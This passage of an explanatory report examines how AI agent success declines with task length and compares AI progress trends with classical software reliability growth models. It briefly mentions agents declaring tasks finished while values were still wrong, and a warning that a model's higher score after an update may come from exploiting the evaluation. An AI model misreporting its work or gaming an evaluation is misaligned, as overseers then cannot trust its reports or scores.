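|---|---|---|
| Adding the instruction | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Lengthening the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for all the values, without the instruction | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists accounted for the largest part of the effect in both models, though they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text) to Qwen3-8B's prompt. They also made Qwen3-8B write 1.42 times as much, so the cause could be either the difficulty of finding the right entry or the longer reasoning. Asking for more values also had a clear effect on gpt-oss-20b.

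The failure rate also rose within runs. If Qwen3-8B had failed at the same rate in the second half of each 48-step sequence as in the first, the share of runs with all 48 steps correct would have been about 50 percentage points higher in the first experiment. This comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption. It shows that the failure rate was higher in the second half for at least some sequences, though not necessarily for most.

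Zhao also used these step-by-step results to check the kind of calculation that researchers have applied to METR's data. For one Qwen3-8B experiment, a frailty analysis gave a within-task shape k of 7.5 when it used only whether each whole task succeeded, and 4.2 when it used the correct steps within each run. The hazard did rise, but less steeply than the whole-task results suggested. The whole-task estimate was higher in all five such comparisons, although the method is known to be biased upwards when it has only a few task lengths.

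### What the decline looks like

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that task success usually follows the constant-accuracy formula, p^n. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs on four kinds of artificial task: updating account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, editing a string, and using a tool to move along a hidden chain of nodes. Of the three curves Mittal compared, p^n fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the other eight, success stayed high up to some task length and then collapsed.

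But accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, which contradicts a constant p. Some of this fall may come from earlier errors carrying forward. If an account balance is wrong after step 5, it will usually still be wrong after step 10, even if the agent does everything in between correctly. The curve comparison also can't establish that p is constant, because its only alternatives were a straight line and a sudden threshold. It didn't include a curve with a gradually changing hazard.

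The results on the tool task are hard to reconcile with a geometric curve.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

If step accuracy were constant, Qwen2.5-72B's success rate of 87 percent at 8 steps would fall to 76 percent at 16 steps, but it fell to 13 percent. Each percentage probably comes from only about 15 runs, since all of them are close to multiples of one fifteenth, but chance alone can't plausibly explain a difference that large. All nine models are well behind current ones, so the task lengths at which they fail are weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

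Mittal's projections for longer tasks don't follow from the formula. Starting from an average step accuracy of 0.61, Mittal projects success rates of 42 percent at 8 steps and 24 percent at 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2 percent, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. A success rate of 42 percent at 8 steps requires a step accuracy of about 0.90, while 24 percent at 100 steps requires about 0.986. Mittal may have calculated success separately for each model and task and then averaged the results. A few model-task pairs with nearly perfect steps would then keep the average high at 100 steps, but that average wouldn't describe any particular agent.

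In *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026), the constant-accuracy formula fits poorly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, including reversing lists, adding long numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each model at each length, which let them measure the shape of the decline in accuracy much more precisely than Mittal did.

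Their explanation starts with attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides which parts of the text are relevant to the next token. Small errors in attention build up over a long sequence. They have no visible effect at first, because the model has to choose one definite token and a slight disturbance doesn't change the choice. Once the total error passes a threshold, the model picks a wrong token. With some further assumptions, this gives the accuracy at length c as

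a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, γ is the lower incomplete gamma function, r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of ways in which the answer can go wrong. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). Here is how that curve compares with constant step accuracy if both reach 50 percent at the same length.

| Length relative to the 50% point | Constant step accuracy | Raju and Netrapalli's curve, q = 2 |
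|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 84% | over 99.9% |
| One half | 71% | 94% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 16% |
| Four times | 6% | 4% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Accuracy stays almost perfect on short tasks, drops quickly as tasks get longer, and then declines more slowly than an exponential. An agent with this curve would look faultless in short tests. But this curve, like METR's, comes from separate tasks of different lengths, so a good fit doesn't prove the proposed mechanism.

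The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fitted when they told the model exactly which method to use. An agent that changes its approach on longer tasks also changes its error rate. This violates stationarity and would make any forecast from short tasks to long ones unreliable.

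### From artificial chains to agent work

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 more realistic tasks in coding, web research and document processing. With the standard agent program, the average success rate was 76.3 percent on tasks that take people up to 5 minutes, 59.8 percent at 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5 percent at 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1 percent at over 2 hours.

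The averages combine types of work with very different results. On a score that gives partial credit, coding scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a coding task of the same length. The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to make a mistake.

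Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if steps failed independently. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 percent of the shortest tasks and 22.2 percent of those lasting 30 minutes to 2 hours. They treat the longer tasks as four times as long, so independent steps would predict a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33 percent. But in human time the ratio is at least 6, which gives a prediction of at most 19 percent, and a ratio of 15 gives one below 2 percent. Success therefore fell more slowly than predicted when length is measured in human time. A ratio of four might be right for the number of agent steps, so the result depends on how one measures length.

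Another finding by Khanal and colleagues fits Zhao's experiments better. The share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask rose from 1 percent on the shortest tasks to 25 percent on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, it rose from 2 to 11 percent. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to errors that persist from step to step, but long tasks could also be harder from the start. We can't tell which explanation is right from these data because the first subtasks differ between short and long tasks.

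Agents doing real work also have chances to recover from errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on computer and web tasks. Language models flagged errors, and three researchers checked every one. Agents recovered without help from 54.8 percent of errors on the computer tasks and 32.8 percent on the web tasks. The median recovery took two or three steps, but the slowest took 78.

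Under the repair formula with a 1 percent error rate, these recovery rates would raise success over 100 steps from 37 percent to 64 and 51 percent, respectively. Recovery rates also differ between models. On computer tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8 percent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4 percent. An improvement like that would let an agent complete longer tasks even if it made just as many mistakes.

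However, the repair formula treats every repaired error as harmless and every unrepaired error as fatal, and neither is true in these data. Agents completed 60.0 percent of the tasks in which they recovered from every identified error, 18.0 percent when they recovered from some, and 20.6 percent when they recovered from none. When agents failed despite recovering from every identified error, they may have recovered too late, or the reviewers may have missed other errors.

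Duan and colleagues also found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5 percent of errors of other types. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, which would make the hazard fall. But some types of error are probably easy to fix every time, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

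Agents can't repair errors they don't notice. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their examples, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of these, the grid still contained a wrong value. The environment had confirmed only that the value was entered successfully, not that it was correct.

Undetected errors can also spoil later work that is otherwise correct. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis sessions, the most common kind of failure specific to long sessions was a correct step that used a wrong result from an earlier one. Such failures depend on earlier steps, but they don't mean the agent has become worse at the work. Counting each one as a new error would exaggerate how much the hazard rises.

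Artificial chains leave out most of these features. They rarely provide feedback such as a failed test, and they usually count any wrong step as a failure. They also make models work out step by step what an agent would normally compute with a short program. Sinha and colleagues note that real tasks may have several correct plans and mistakes that are easy to undo, so they regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. These step error rates shouldn't be used to predict success on METR's tasks. But the experiments do show that, even on very simple work, a step's difficulty can depend on the length of the whole task, and earlier errors can make later ones more likely.

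### Dividing a long task

To test whether a fresh start partway through helps, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value at step 24. The failure rate for each block of six steps was between 1.4 and 4.6 percent, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. The new task had shorter lists and none of the earlier reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which of these made the difference.

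Shortening the context can make agents less reliable. When Mittal shortened the history but kept the same number of steps, success fell faster as tasks got longer, probably because the models lost information they still needed. *LEAD* (2026) found that separating a long puzzle into isolated steps improved reliability more than shortening the context did. Writing down the essential information may also help. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) reports that models kept a written counter correctly, but in an earlier experiment with 196 dependent tool calls, they lost track of the round number, which they had to remember implicitly.

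How much a fresh start helps depends on the information the new run receives. Zhao supplied a midpoint known to be correct, but an agent in ordinary use would have to check its own work first. If it passes on a wrong value as correct, the final result will be wrong even if every later step succeeds.

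## How do software reliability growth models forecast improvement?

Software reliability growth models describe a program that changes as its developers test it and fix what goes wrong, whereas survival curves describe an agent that stays the same while its tasks get longer. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) traces the first of these growth models to the early 1970s.

### From a failure log to a forecast

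A failure occurs when a program's output does not meet its requirements, and a fault is the defect in the code that causes the failure. Testers run the program and record the time of each failure, and developers then remove the fault responsible. The developers want to use the times between failures to predict how often the program will fail next month, or how much more testing it needs before release.

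Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models*, reprints a log of 136 failures that the engineer John Musa published. The first ten gaps between failures average 57 seconds of processor time and the last ten about 42 minutes. But the last ten range from 6 minutes to 1 hour 43 minutes, so a model has to separate the improving trend from this scatter.

Most models forecast improvement using a function m(t), the expected number of failures by testing time t. Its slope is the failure intensity, λ(t). If m(t) rises from 60 to 62 over a week, the failure intensity is about 2 per week. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, recommend measuring t in processor time, because a program that isn't running can't fail.

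Failure intensity and hazard rate measure different things, but their formulas can look alike. Abdel-Ghaly complains that several writers call one growth model the "Weibull process" only because its failure intensity has the same form as a Weibull hazard.

### Models with a limited number of faults

In 1972 Jelinski and Moranda proposed a model in which a program starts with N faults. Each fault causes failures at the same rate φ, independently of the others, and developers remove it as soon as it does. After n repairs, the failure intensity is

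λ = (N − n) × φ

With N = 100 and φ = 0.05 per week, the program initially fails five times a week. Each repair lowers the failure intensity by 0.05, so it falls to 1.85 per week after 63 repairs and to zero after 100, when no faults remain. To fit the model, engineers choose the N and φ that make the observed gaps between failures most probable. If the gaps show no tendency to lengthen, the best-fitting N is infinite, meaning the repairs have had no visible effect.

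Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, used a smooth curve instead of steps:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)), with failure intensity λ(t) = ab × e^(−bt)

Here a is the number of failures expected if testing continued forever, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. The number of failures in any period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, so the chance of no failures between t and t + x is e^(−(m(t+x) − m(t))).

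If we don't know N in the Jelinski-Moranda model and describe our uncertainty with a Poisson distribution of mean a, we get the Goel-Okumoto model. In both models, failures eventually run out. Musa's "basic execution time model" uses the same curve but measures t in processor time.

### Models in which failures never run out

Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, offered an alternative in which successive repairs help less and less. The failure intensity falls by a constant proportion with each expected failure, λ = λ0 × e^(−θm), which leads to

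m(t) = ln(1 + λ0θt)/θ, with failure intensity λ(t) = λ0/(1 + λ0θt)

where λ0 is the initial failure intensity. With λ0 = 5 per week and θ = 0.0135, each repair lowers the failure intensity by about 1.3 percent. The first repair prevents 0.067 failures per week and the hundredth only 0.018. The expected number of failures has no upper limit, and late in testing the failure intensity halves each time the total testing time doubles. Musa and Ackerman consider this curve especially suitable when people use some functions much more than others, since testing then exposes the faults in the busiest parts first.

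The power-law model began with hardware. In 1964 Duane observed that a system's cumulative failures roughly follow a straight line when both failures and time are on logarithmic scales. Crow later added the assumption that failures follow a Poisson process. The curve is

m(t) = A × t^δ, with failure intensity λ(t) = Aδ × t^(δ−1)

The system is improving if δ is below 1 and getting worse if δ is above 1. With δ = 0.7, ten times as much testing produces five times as many failures and halves the failure intensity. The formula gives an infinite failure intensity at t = 0, so it can't describe the very beginning of testing.

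Littlewood and Verrall's 1973 model allows for repairs that fail or do harm. The program has a constant failure rate between one repair and the next, but nobody knows this rate exactly, so the model gives it a gamma distribution. Averaging over the possible rates, the chance that the gap before the i-th failure exceeds t is

(ψ(i)/(ψ(i) + t))^α

where α is the shape of the gamma distribution and ψ(i) usually increases in a straight line with i. The expected failure intensity just after a repair is α/ψ(i). Suppose α is 2 and a repair raises ψ from 10 to 11 hours. The expected failure intensity falls from 0.20 to 0.18 per hour, but the model still gives a 46 percent chance that the program's true failure rate has gone up. In the long run, the typical gap grows in proportion to the number of repairs, so the number of failures grows roughly with the square root of testing time.

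### Similar fits, different forecasts

Three models give about 63 expected failures in a program's first 20 weeks of testing: Goel-Okumoto with a = 100 and b = 0.05 per week, Musa-Okumoto with λ0 = 5 and θ = 0.0135, and a power law with δ = 0.7.

| Week | Failures so far, Goel-Okumoto | Failures so far, Musa-Okumoto | Failures so far, power law | Failures per week, Goel-Okumoto | Failures per week, Musa-Okumoto | Failures per week, power law |
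|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 22 | 24 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 39 | 38 | 39 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 92 | 109 | 120 | 0.41 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 99 | 152 | 195 | 0.034 | 0.65 | 1.4 |

During the first 20 weeks, the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto curves never differ by more than 1.2 expected failures. Chance alone would typically move the count at week 20 by about 8 in either direction, so the developers cannot realistically tell which curve is right.

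The choice of model makes little difference over the next four weeks, when the three models predict about 7, 8 and 9 failures. By week 100, however, the predicted failure intensity under Musa-Okumoto is 19 times that under Goel-Okumoto. The chance of no failures in the following week is 53 percent under Musa-Okumoto, compared with 97 percent under Goel-Okumoto.

The gap between forecasts is even larger for the release date. Suppose the developers will release the program once it fails no more than once every ten weeks. The program reaches this target in week 78 under Goel-Okumoto, in week 726 (almost 14 years after testing began) under Musa-Okumoto, and after more than 11,000 years under the power law.

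A good fit to past failures is therefore weak evidence for a forecast far beyond them, because the long-range forecast depends mostly on what each model assumes about faults that testers haven't yet found. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about that assumption. In an example from Musa and Ackerman, testers had seen 98 failures, and the basic model estimated a total of 105, with 95 percent limits of 101 and 115. Those limits allow for chance, but they are calculated on the assumption that the model's curve has the right shape. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the expected number of failures grows without limit, so there would be no total to estimate.

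### Most faults rarely cause failures

The Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models treat all faults as equally likely to cause a failure. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM found that real faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures, and that most do so very rarely. Most of the benefit of repairs came from removing a few frequent faults, which users found early in a program's life.

A hypothetical program has 50 frequent faults, each causing 0.1 failures per week, and 1,000 rare ones, each causing 0.0005. The frequent faults make up 5 percent of the total but cause 91 percent of the initial failures. After 50 weeks of testing, developers will have removed about 74 faults and reduced the failure intensity from 5.5 to 0.52 failures per week. Nearly all of the roughly 976 remaining faults are rare, and removing one of these would lower the failure intensity by only 0.1 percent.

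Models that treat all faults as equal tend to be too optimistic because early repairs remove the faults that cause failures most often, and the quick drop in failures makes it look as though few faults are left. The number of remaining faults is also a poor guide to reliability. In the example, the program has become ten times as reliable while keeping 93 percent of its faults.

Littlewood revised the Jelinski-Moranda model in 1981 to let faults differ. Each of the N faults has its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution with shape α and rate parameter c. After n repairs and a total testing time t, the failure intensity is

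λ = (N − n) × α/(c + t)

The average rate of a remaining fault, α/(c + t), falls with time because faults with high rates tend to cause failures first. Vaupel and colleagues described the same selection effect in human populations. In Littlewood's model, the failure intensity falls even between repairs, because a period without failures is evidence that the remaining faults have low rates.

Adams also concluded that once a program has been in use for hundreds of months, a typical user is better off waiting for a failure than installing every available repair in advance, because a repair can introduce new faults.

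### The assumptions behind the curves

**Independent failures.** All these models assume that one failure doesn't trigger another. Real failures can come in clusters, for example when one corrupted file causes several. If failures always came in pairs, the variance of the count would be twice what a Poisson distribution implies, and an accurate confidence interval would be about 1.4 times as wide as the Poisson one. Some later models include dependent faults, which cause failures only through other faults.

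**Repairs that add no faults.** Jelinski-Moranda, Goel-Okumoto and Littlewood's 1981 model all assume perfect repair. Littlewood-Verrall relaxes this assumption, as do "imperfect debugging" versions of the other models. In a simple version of Goel-Okumoto, each repair introduces r new faults on average, and

m(t) = a/(1 − r) × (1 − e^(−b(1−r)t))

With a = 100, b = 0.05 and one new fault for every ten repairs, the expected total number of faults rises from 100 to 111, and the failure intensity at week 100 is 0.056 failures per week instead of 0.034. If every repair introduces one new fault on average, the program never improves.

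The operational profile is the set of inputs a program receives in use and how often each occurs. Suppose a program fails on 1 in 10,000 searches and 1 in 100 exports, and 99 percent of users' requests are searches and the rest are exports. Users then see about 2 failures per 10,000 requests, while testers who split their requests evenly between searches and exports see about 50. Because the failure rate depends on the mix of inputs, testing should resemble use if it is meant to predict the failure rate users will see.

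Musa and Ackerman therefore recommend choosing test cases at random, in proportion to their frequency in use. Testers can save time by repeating common cases less often, but they then need to estimate how much faster this makes failures appear. All the classical models need a realistic usage profile. Brocklehurst (1995), in *Software Reliability Prediction*, explains that they treat the program as a single unit, so failures in one environment can't be used to predict those in another. Predicting across environments would require separate data on the program's components and how much each environment uses them.

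Software reliability growth models assume that the product and test process are stable. Failure intensity falls throughout testing, but stationarity here means that the same parameters describe the fall from beginning to end. New features, a different test team or a move to another part of the program can all violate this assumption.

Change-point models let the parameters change at a particular time. If b halves from 0.05 to 0.025 at week 20 in the Goel-Okumoto example, the failure intensity at week 100 is 0.12 instead of 0.034. But Brocklehurst notes that a change is hard to distinguish from a few unusual gaps until much more data are available. Refitting an ordinary model after every failure lets its predictions adapt somewhat, though each fit still assumes a smooth trend.

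The assumption is harder to interpret for AI systems, where a "repair" may mean retraining the whole model, as Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) suggest in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*.

### Checking predictions one failure at a time

Abdel-Ghaly tested the models on data they had not yet been fitted to. For Musa's log, the test fitted each model to about the first 35 gaps between failures, predicted the next gap, compared the prediction with the actual gap, and then refitted the model with that gap included. Repeating these steps produced about 100 predictions from each model.

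Each prediction is a probability distribution, so a single observed gap between failures can't show whether it was right. For each prediction, Abdel-Ghaly calculated the probability that the model had given to a gap no longer than the observed one. If the predictions are accurate, this probability should be below 20 percent a fifth of the time, below 50 percent half the time, and so on. Too many low values mean that failures arrive sooner than predicted and the model is too optimistic. The bias score in the table is the largest difference between the expected and actual share of probabilities below any such level.

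A second measure multiplies the probability densities a model assigned to the observed gaps. It penalises erratic predictions as well as biased ones. The last column gives the ratio of this product to the Jelinski-Moranda model's.

| Model | Bias score | Likelihood compared with Jelinski-Moranda |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | 0.19 | 1 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 0.15 | 5 |
| Power law | 0.16 | 140 |
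| Littlewood-Verrall | 0.14 | 220 |
| Littlewood (1981) | 0.08 | 7,300 |

Jelinski-Moranda was too optimistic and Littlewood-Verrall too pessimistic. Only Littlewood's 1981 model had a bias small enough to be due to chance. Jelinski-Moranda's predictions also got worse over time. Up to about the 90th failure, 24 of its 55 probabilities were above one half, close to what an accurate model would produce, but only 10 of the last 46 were.

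The ranking differed on other programs. Abdel-Ghaly compared ten models on 18 logs of this kind and eight models on 11 sets of failure counts, and found that no model was best on all of them. Models that treat all faults as equal did badly on most data sets, which supports Adams's view that faults are unequal. Littlewood-Verrall and the power law tended to be too pessimistic, while Littlewood's 1981 model was often close to the truth.

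### Recalibrating a biased model

Forecasters can use a model's consistent bias to correct its next prediction. Suppose 35 percent of past failures arrived by the time at which the model had put the probability of failure at 20 percent. Recalibration changes the next 20 percent prediction to 35 percent and adjusts every other probability in the same way. If F(t) is the model's predicted probability of a failure by time t, and G is the curve relating past predicted probabilities to the observed shares of failures, the corrected prediction is G(F(t)).

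Brocklehurst tested recalibration on seven data sets, using eight standard models and several that don't assume a particular formula. On one data set, every original model was biased and recalibration removed the bias from all of them. On another, Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto remained too optimistic because most of their errors came near the end, so corrections based on their earlier predictions were too small. Recalibrating with only recent predictions helped these two models but made most of the others' predictions more erratic. Recalibration also depends on stationarity, but of the model's errors rather than the program's failures.

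Brocklehurst also tested a procedure that automatically switched to whichever model had recently predicted best. With a suitable choice of how far back to look, it did about as well as the best individual model. Users wouldn't need to know in advance which model suited the program, but they would still need a log with enough failures to compare the models, which is a serious obstacle for very reliable systems.

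### Longer forecasts

These checks cover only predictions of the next failure. Abdel-Ghaly warns that a model that predicts current reliability well may still predict poorly how long it will take to reach a target. In the 20-week example, all three models could pass a one-step check and still give release dates centuries apart.

AT&T had more success with long forecasts for its telephone exchange software, which ran to several million lines of code. Dennis Christenson described the work in *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988). The Musa-Okumoto parameter θ had been almost constant from one release to the next, so Christenson reused it and estimated only λ0 from 13 weeks of trial use. According to Musa and Ackerman, the predicted failure intensity was at most 13 percent too high over two years for one release, and 5 percent too high after a year for another.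 Earlier releases had already shown how failure intensity declined over a long period, so Christenson didn't have to estimate the shape of the curve from 13 weeks of data.

Hewlett-Packard also used data from one product to predict the failure rate of another. Its engineers tested a computer terminal's built-in software so intensively that it failed at about 48,000 times the rate that customers' repair records later suggested. They applied the same factor to a second terminal and predicted a failure rate of 1.41 percent per year. The observed rate was 1.58 percent. The factor presumably also reflected failures that customers never reported, so it could be reused only because the testing, the customers and the method of counting failures were similar for both terminals.

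## Do growth models describe the improvement from one AI version to the next?

METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially with release date. If each version's hazard rate is constant during a task, failure rates have fallen roughly exponentially, as they do over testing time in the Goel-Okumoto model. But a matching curve doesn't show that AI improves for the reasons the model assumes, and how long the trend is likely to last depends on why AI improves.

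### From time horizons to failure rates

With a constant hazard, λ = ln(2)/h. If the horizon starts at h0 and doubles every D months, then after τ months

h = h0 × 2^(τ/D) and λ = λ0 × e^(−bτ), with b = ln(2)/D

An agent with a 16-hour horizon fails 0.043 times per human hour of work. If horizons double every 4 months, b is 0.173 per month, so the hazard falls by 16 percent a month. A year later, the best agent has a horizon of 128 hours and fails 0.0054 times per human hour.

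Other growth models imply other horizon trends.

| Growth model, in calendar time | How the hazard falls | How the horizon grows |
|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | exponentially | exponentially |
| Musa-Okumoto | as 1/(1 + cτ) | in a straight line |
| Jelinski-Moranda, with repairs at a steady pace | in a straight line to zero | along a hyperbola, becoming infinite on a fixed date |

METR compared these three horizon trends, though not as growth models, using AI models released between early 2019 and March 2025. It reports that the exponential fitted much better than the straight line or the hyperbola. METR also rejects a logistic trend, in which growth eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. Small differences in the early data could also greatly change the ceiling that a logistic trend predicts.

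If the hazard follows a Weibull curve whose shape κ stays the same from version to version, the hazard at any fixed task length still falls exponentially, but at a different rate, as e^(−κbτ). With κ = 0.6 and horizons doubling every 4 months, the hazard halves every 6.7 months.

The Goel-Okumoto parameter a is harder to apply to the horizon trend. In the original model, a = λ0/b is the number of failures expected if testing continued forever. In the horizon trend, λ0 is measured per human hour of work and b per calendar month, so their ratio isn't a number of failures unless we also know how much work agents do each month. Suppose they do 1,000 human hours of work a month, starting with the 16-hour horizon. They initially fail at a rate of 43 times a month, but the rate keeps falling, and the expected total is 250 failures. If they do twice as much work each month, the total is 500. If their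 workload instead doubles every 4 months, they keep failing 43 times a month and the total grows without limit. Here a depends on how much people use the agents and doesn't measure how many faults the agents contain.

### Retraining is not repair

In the Goel-Okumoto model, failures become rarer because each repair removes one of a finite number of faults without changing the rest of the program. Developers mostly improve an AI model by training it further or training a new one. Either method changes a huge number of parameters together, so it can alter behaviour that was already correct.

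Pan and colleagues, who count retraining as a repair, warn that an update can degrade earlier abilities and that a higher score afterward may come from exploiting the evaluation. Growth models with imperfect debugging allow for harmful repairs, but they still assume a program with separate faults, each of which a developer could in principle find and remove. An agent's tendency to misread vague instructions has no single place in the agent where a developer could remove it. The tendency may cause a failure in two runs out of six and disappear when someone rewords the task.

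METR's trend doesn't follow a single product either. It combines models from several companies, and correcting a weakness in one company's model doesn't fix another's. The trend also depends mainly on models at the frontier. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which extends the method to other benchmarks, includes only models that set a new record in each trend line. If successive releases have horizons of 2, 5, 4 and 9 hours, the trend line uses only 2, 5 and 9. A sequence of records can never fall, even if many upgrades perform worse for the people who install them. Selecting only records also favours models whose horizons were overestimated by chance.

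METR's published runs could provide a partial check, since successive models attempted many of the same tasks. One could count the tasks that an earlier version nearly always solved but its successor usually failed; a growth model with perfect repair predicts that there would be none.

### Improvement as a function of effort

Duane's power law offers a different explanation for the same trend. If E is the total effort that developers have put into training, the hazard might be

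λ = C × E^(−γ)

Each doubling of effort then cuts the hazard by the same proportion, but requires twice as much added effort as the one before. If effort grows exponentially, as e^(gτ), the hazard again falls exponentially in calendar time, as e^(−γgτ). The horizon's doubling time equals the doubling time of effort divided by γ.

Suppose effort doubles every 6 months and horizons double every 4 months. Then γ is 1.5. The table shows how the horizon would change under different assumptions about future effort.

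| Future effort | Horizon after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total keeps quadrupling every year | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| Total doubles every year | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Developers add the same amount every year, at today's rate | 3.7 times | 7.3 times | 17 times |

Goel-Okumoto in calendar time predicts the first row regardless of effort. The power law predicts a slowdown as soon as effort grows more slowly, which it eventually must if effort means money or computer chips. While effort grows at a steady exponential rate, the two models fit the past equally well, because the logarithm of effort rises linearly with the date. To tell them apart, we would need data from a period when effort grew at a different rate, or from companies whose effort grew at different rates.

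Duane's own model requires γ to be below 1. In that model γ = 1 − δ, and δ has to be positive because otherwise the cumulative number of failures would fall as testing continued. With effort doubling every 6 months, a horizon doubling time of 7 months gives a γ of 0.86, which is within the limit. A doubling time of 4 months gives 1.5, so explaining the faster trend therefore requires either faster growth in effort or a more general learning curve that doesn't come from counting failures.

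Effort may also depend on earlier progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study, which found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If better agents help develop their successors faster, horizons can grow faster than exponentially even if γ stays constant. Neither the Goel-Okumoto model nor a power law with steadily growing effort includes this feedback.

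### Which clock to use

Musa measured testing in processor time. For AI versions, it is less clear what the equivalent would be.

The main reason to use release dates is that they are public, but they also reflect commercial decisions and safety reviews. If a company holds back a finished model for six months, the model's point on the chart moves to the right even though the model hasn't changed. Nguyen and Fithian describe the exponential trend as entirely empirical.

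Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is closer to a measure of effort. But better training methods get more out of the same compute, so anyone who fits a curve to compute alone would attribute the gains from those methods to added compute. Companies also often keep their compute figures secret.

The number of training tasks is probably the closest match to testing and repair. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Newsroom America reports that this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Measured against the number of training tasks, failure rates should fall fastest for work that is easy to check. A training task still differs from a test in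 the classical models, because one failed attempt doesn't identify a fault for a developer to remove.

Hours of use would be the natural measure of time in a growth model if the failures users encounter led directly to corrections. Some of these failures presumably influence later training, but indirectly and in ways that developers mostly don't disclose. Turning a count of failures into a failure rate also requires a record of how much people used the system, which Pan and colleagues say is rarely available.

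A trend can look stationary when measured against effort but not against calendar time. If horizons switch from doubling every 7 months to doubling every 4, the calendar model needs a new value of b, but a power law with γ = 1 fits both periods with the same parameters if effort went from growing 3.3-fold a year to growing 8-fold a year.

### Has the rate of improvement stayed the same?

A Goel-Okumoto curve in calendar time needs a single value of b, and therefore a constant doubling time. Published estimates of the doubling time have become shorter. Kwa and colleagues estimated 212 days for models released from 2019 to early 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated about 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues gives 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

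| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in horizon over a year | Hazard left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times | 30% |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times | 25% |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2025 to August | 135 days | 6.5 times | 15% |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 14% |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 10% |

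The estimated b has almost doubled, but the five estimates aren't independent, because their periods overlap and many of the same models appear in several rows. The 2025 estimate also covers less than eight months of releases.

METR also changed its task suite, which can by itself alter the estimated doubling time. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the doubling time is 5.2 months using horizons from the original suite and 3.6 months using those from the 1.1 suite.

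METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models when it introduced the 1.1 suite. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed major changes to the program that connects them to tools. Results from the new suite therefore can't show whether progress was slower in 2019–2022. The original suite covers those years, but the earliest models could do little beyond its single-step tasks, so their part of the trend is based on a different kind of work from the later part.

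Part of the growth in the two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unusually easy, because the frontier crossed most of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of 59 minutes. This may shorten doubling times calculated from 2023 onwards, but it can't explain fast growth since early 2025.

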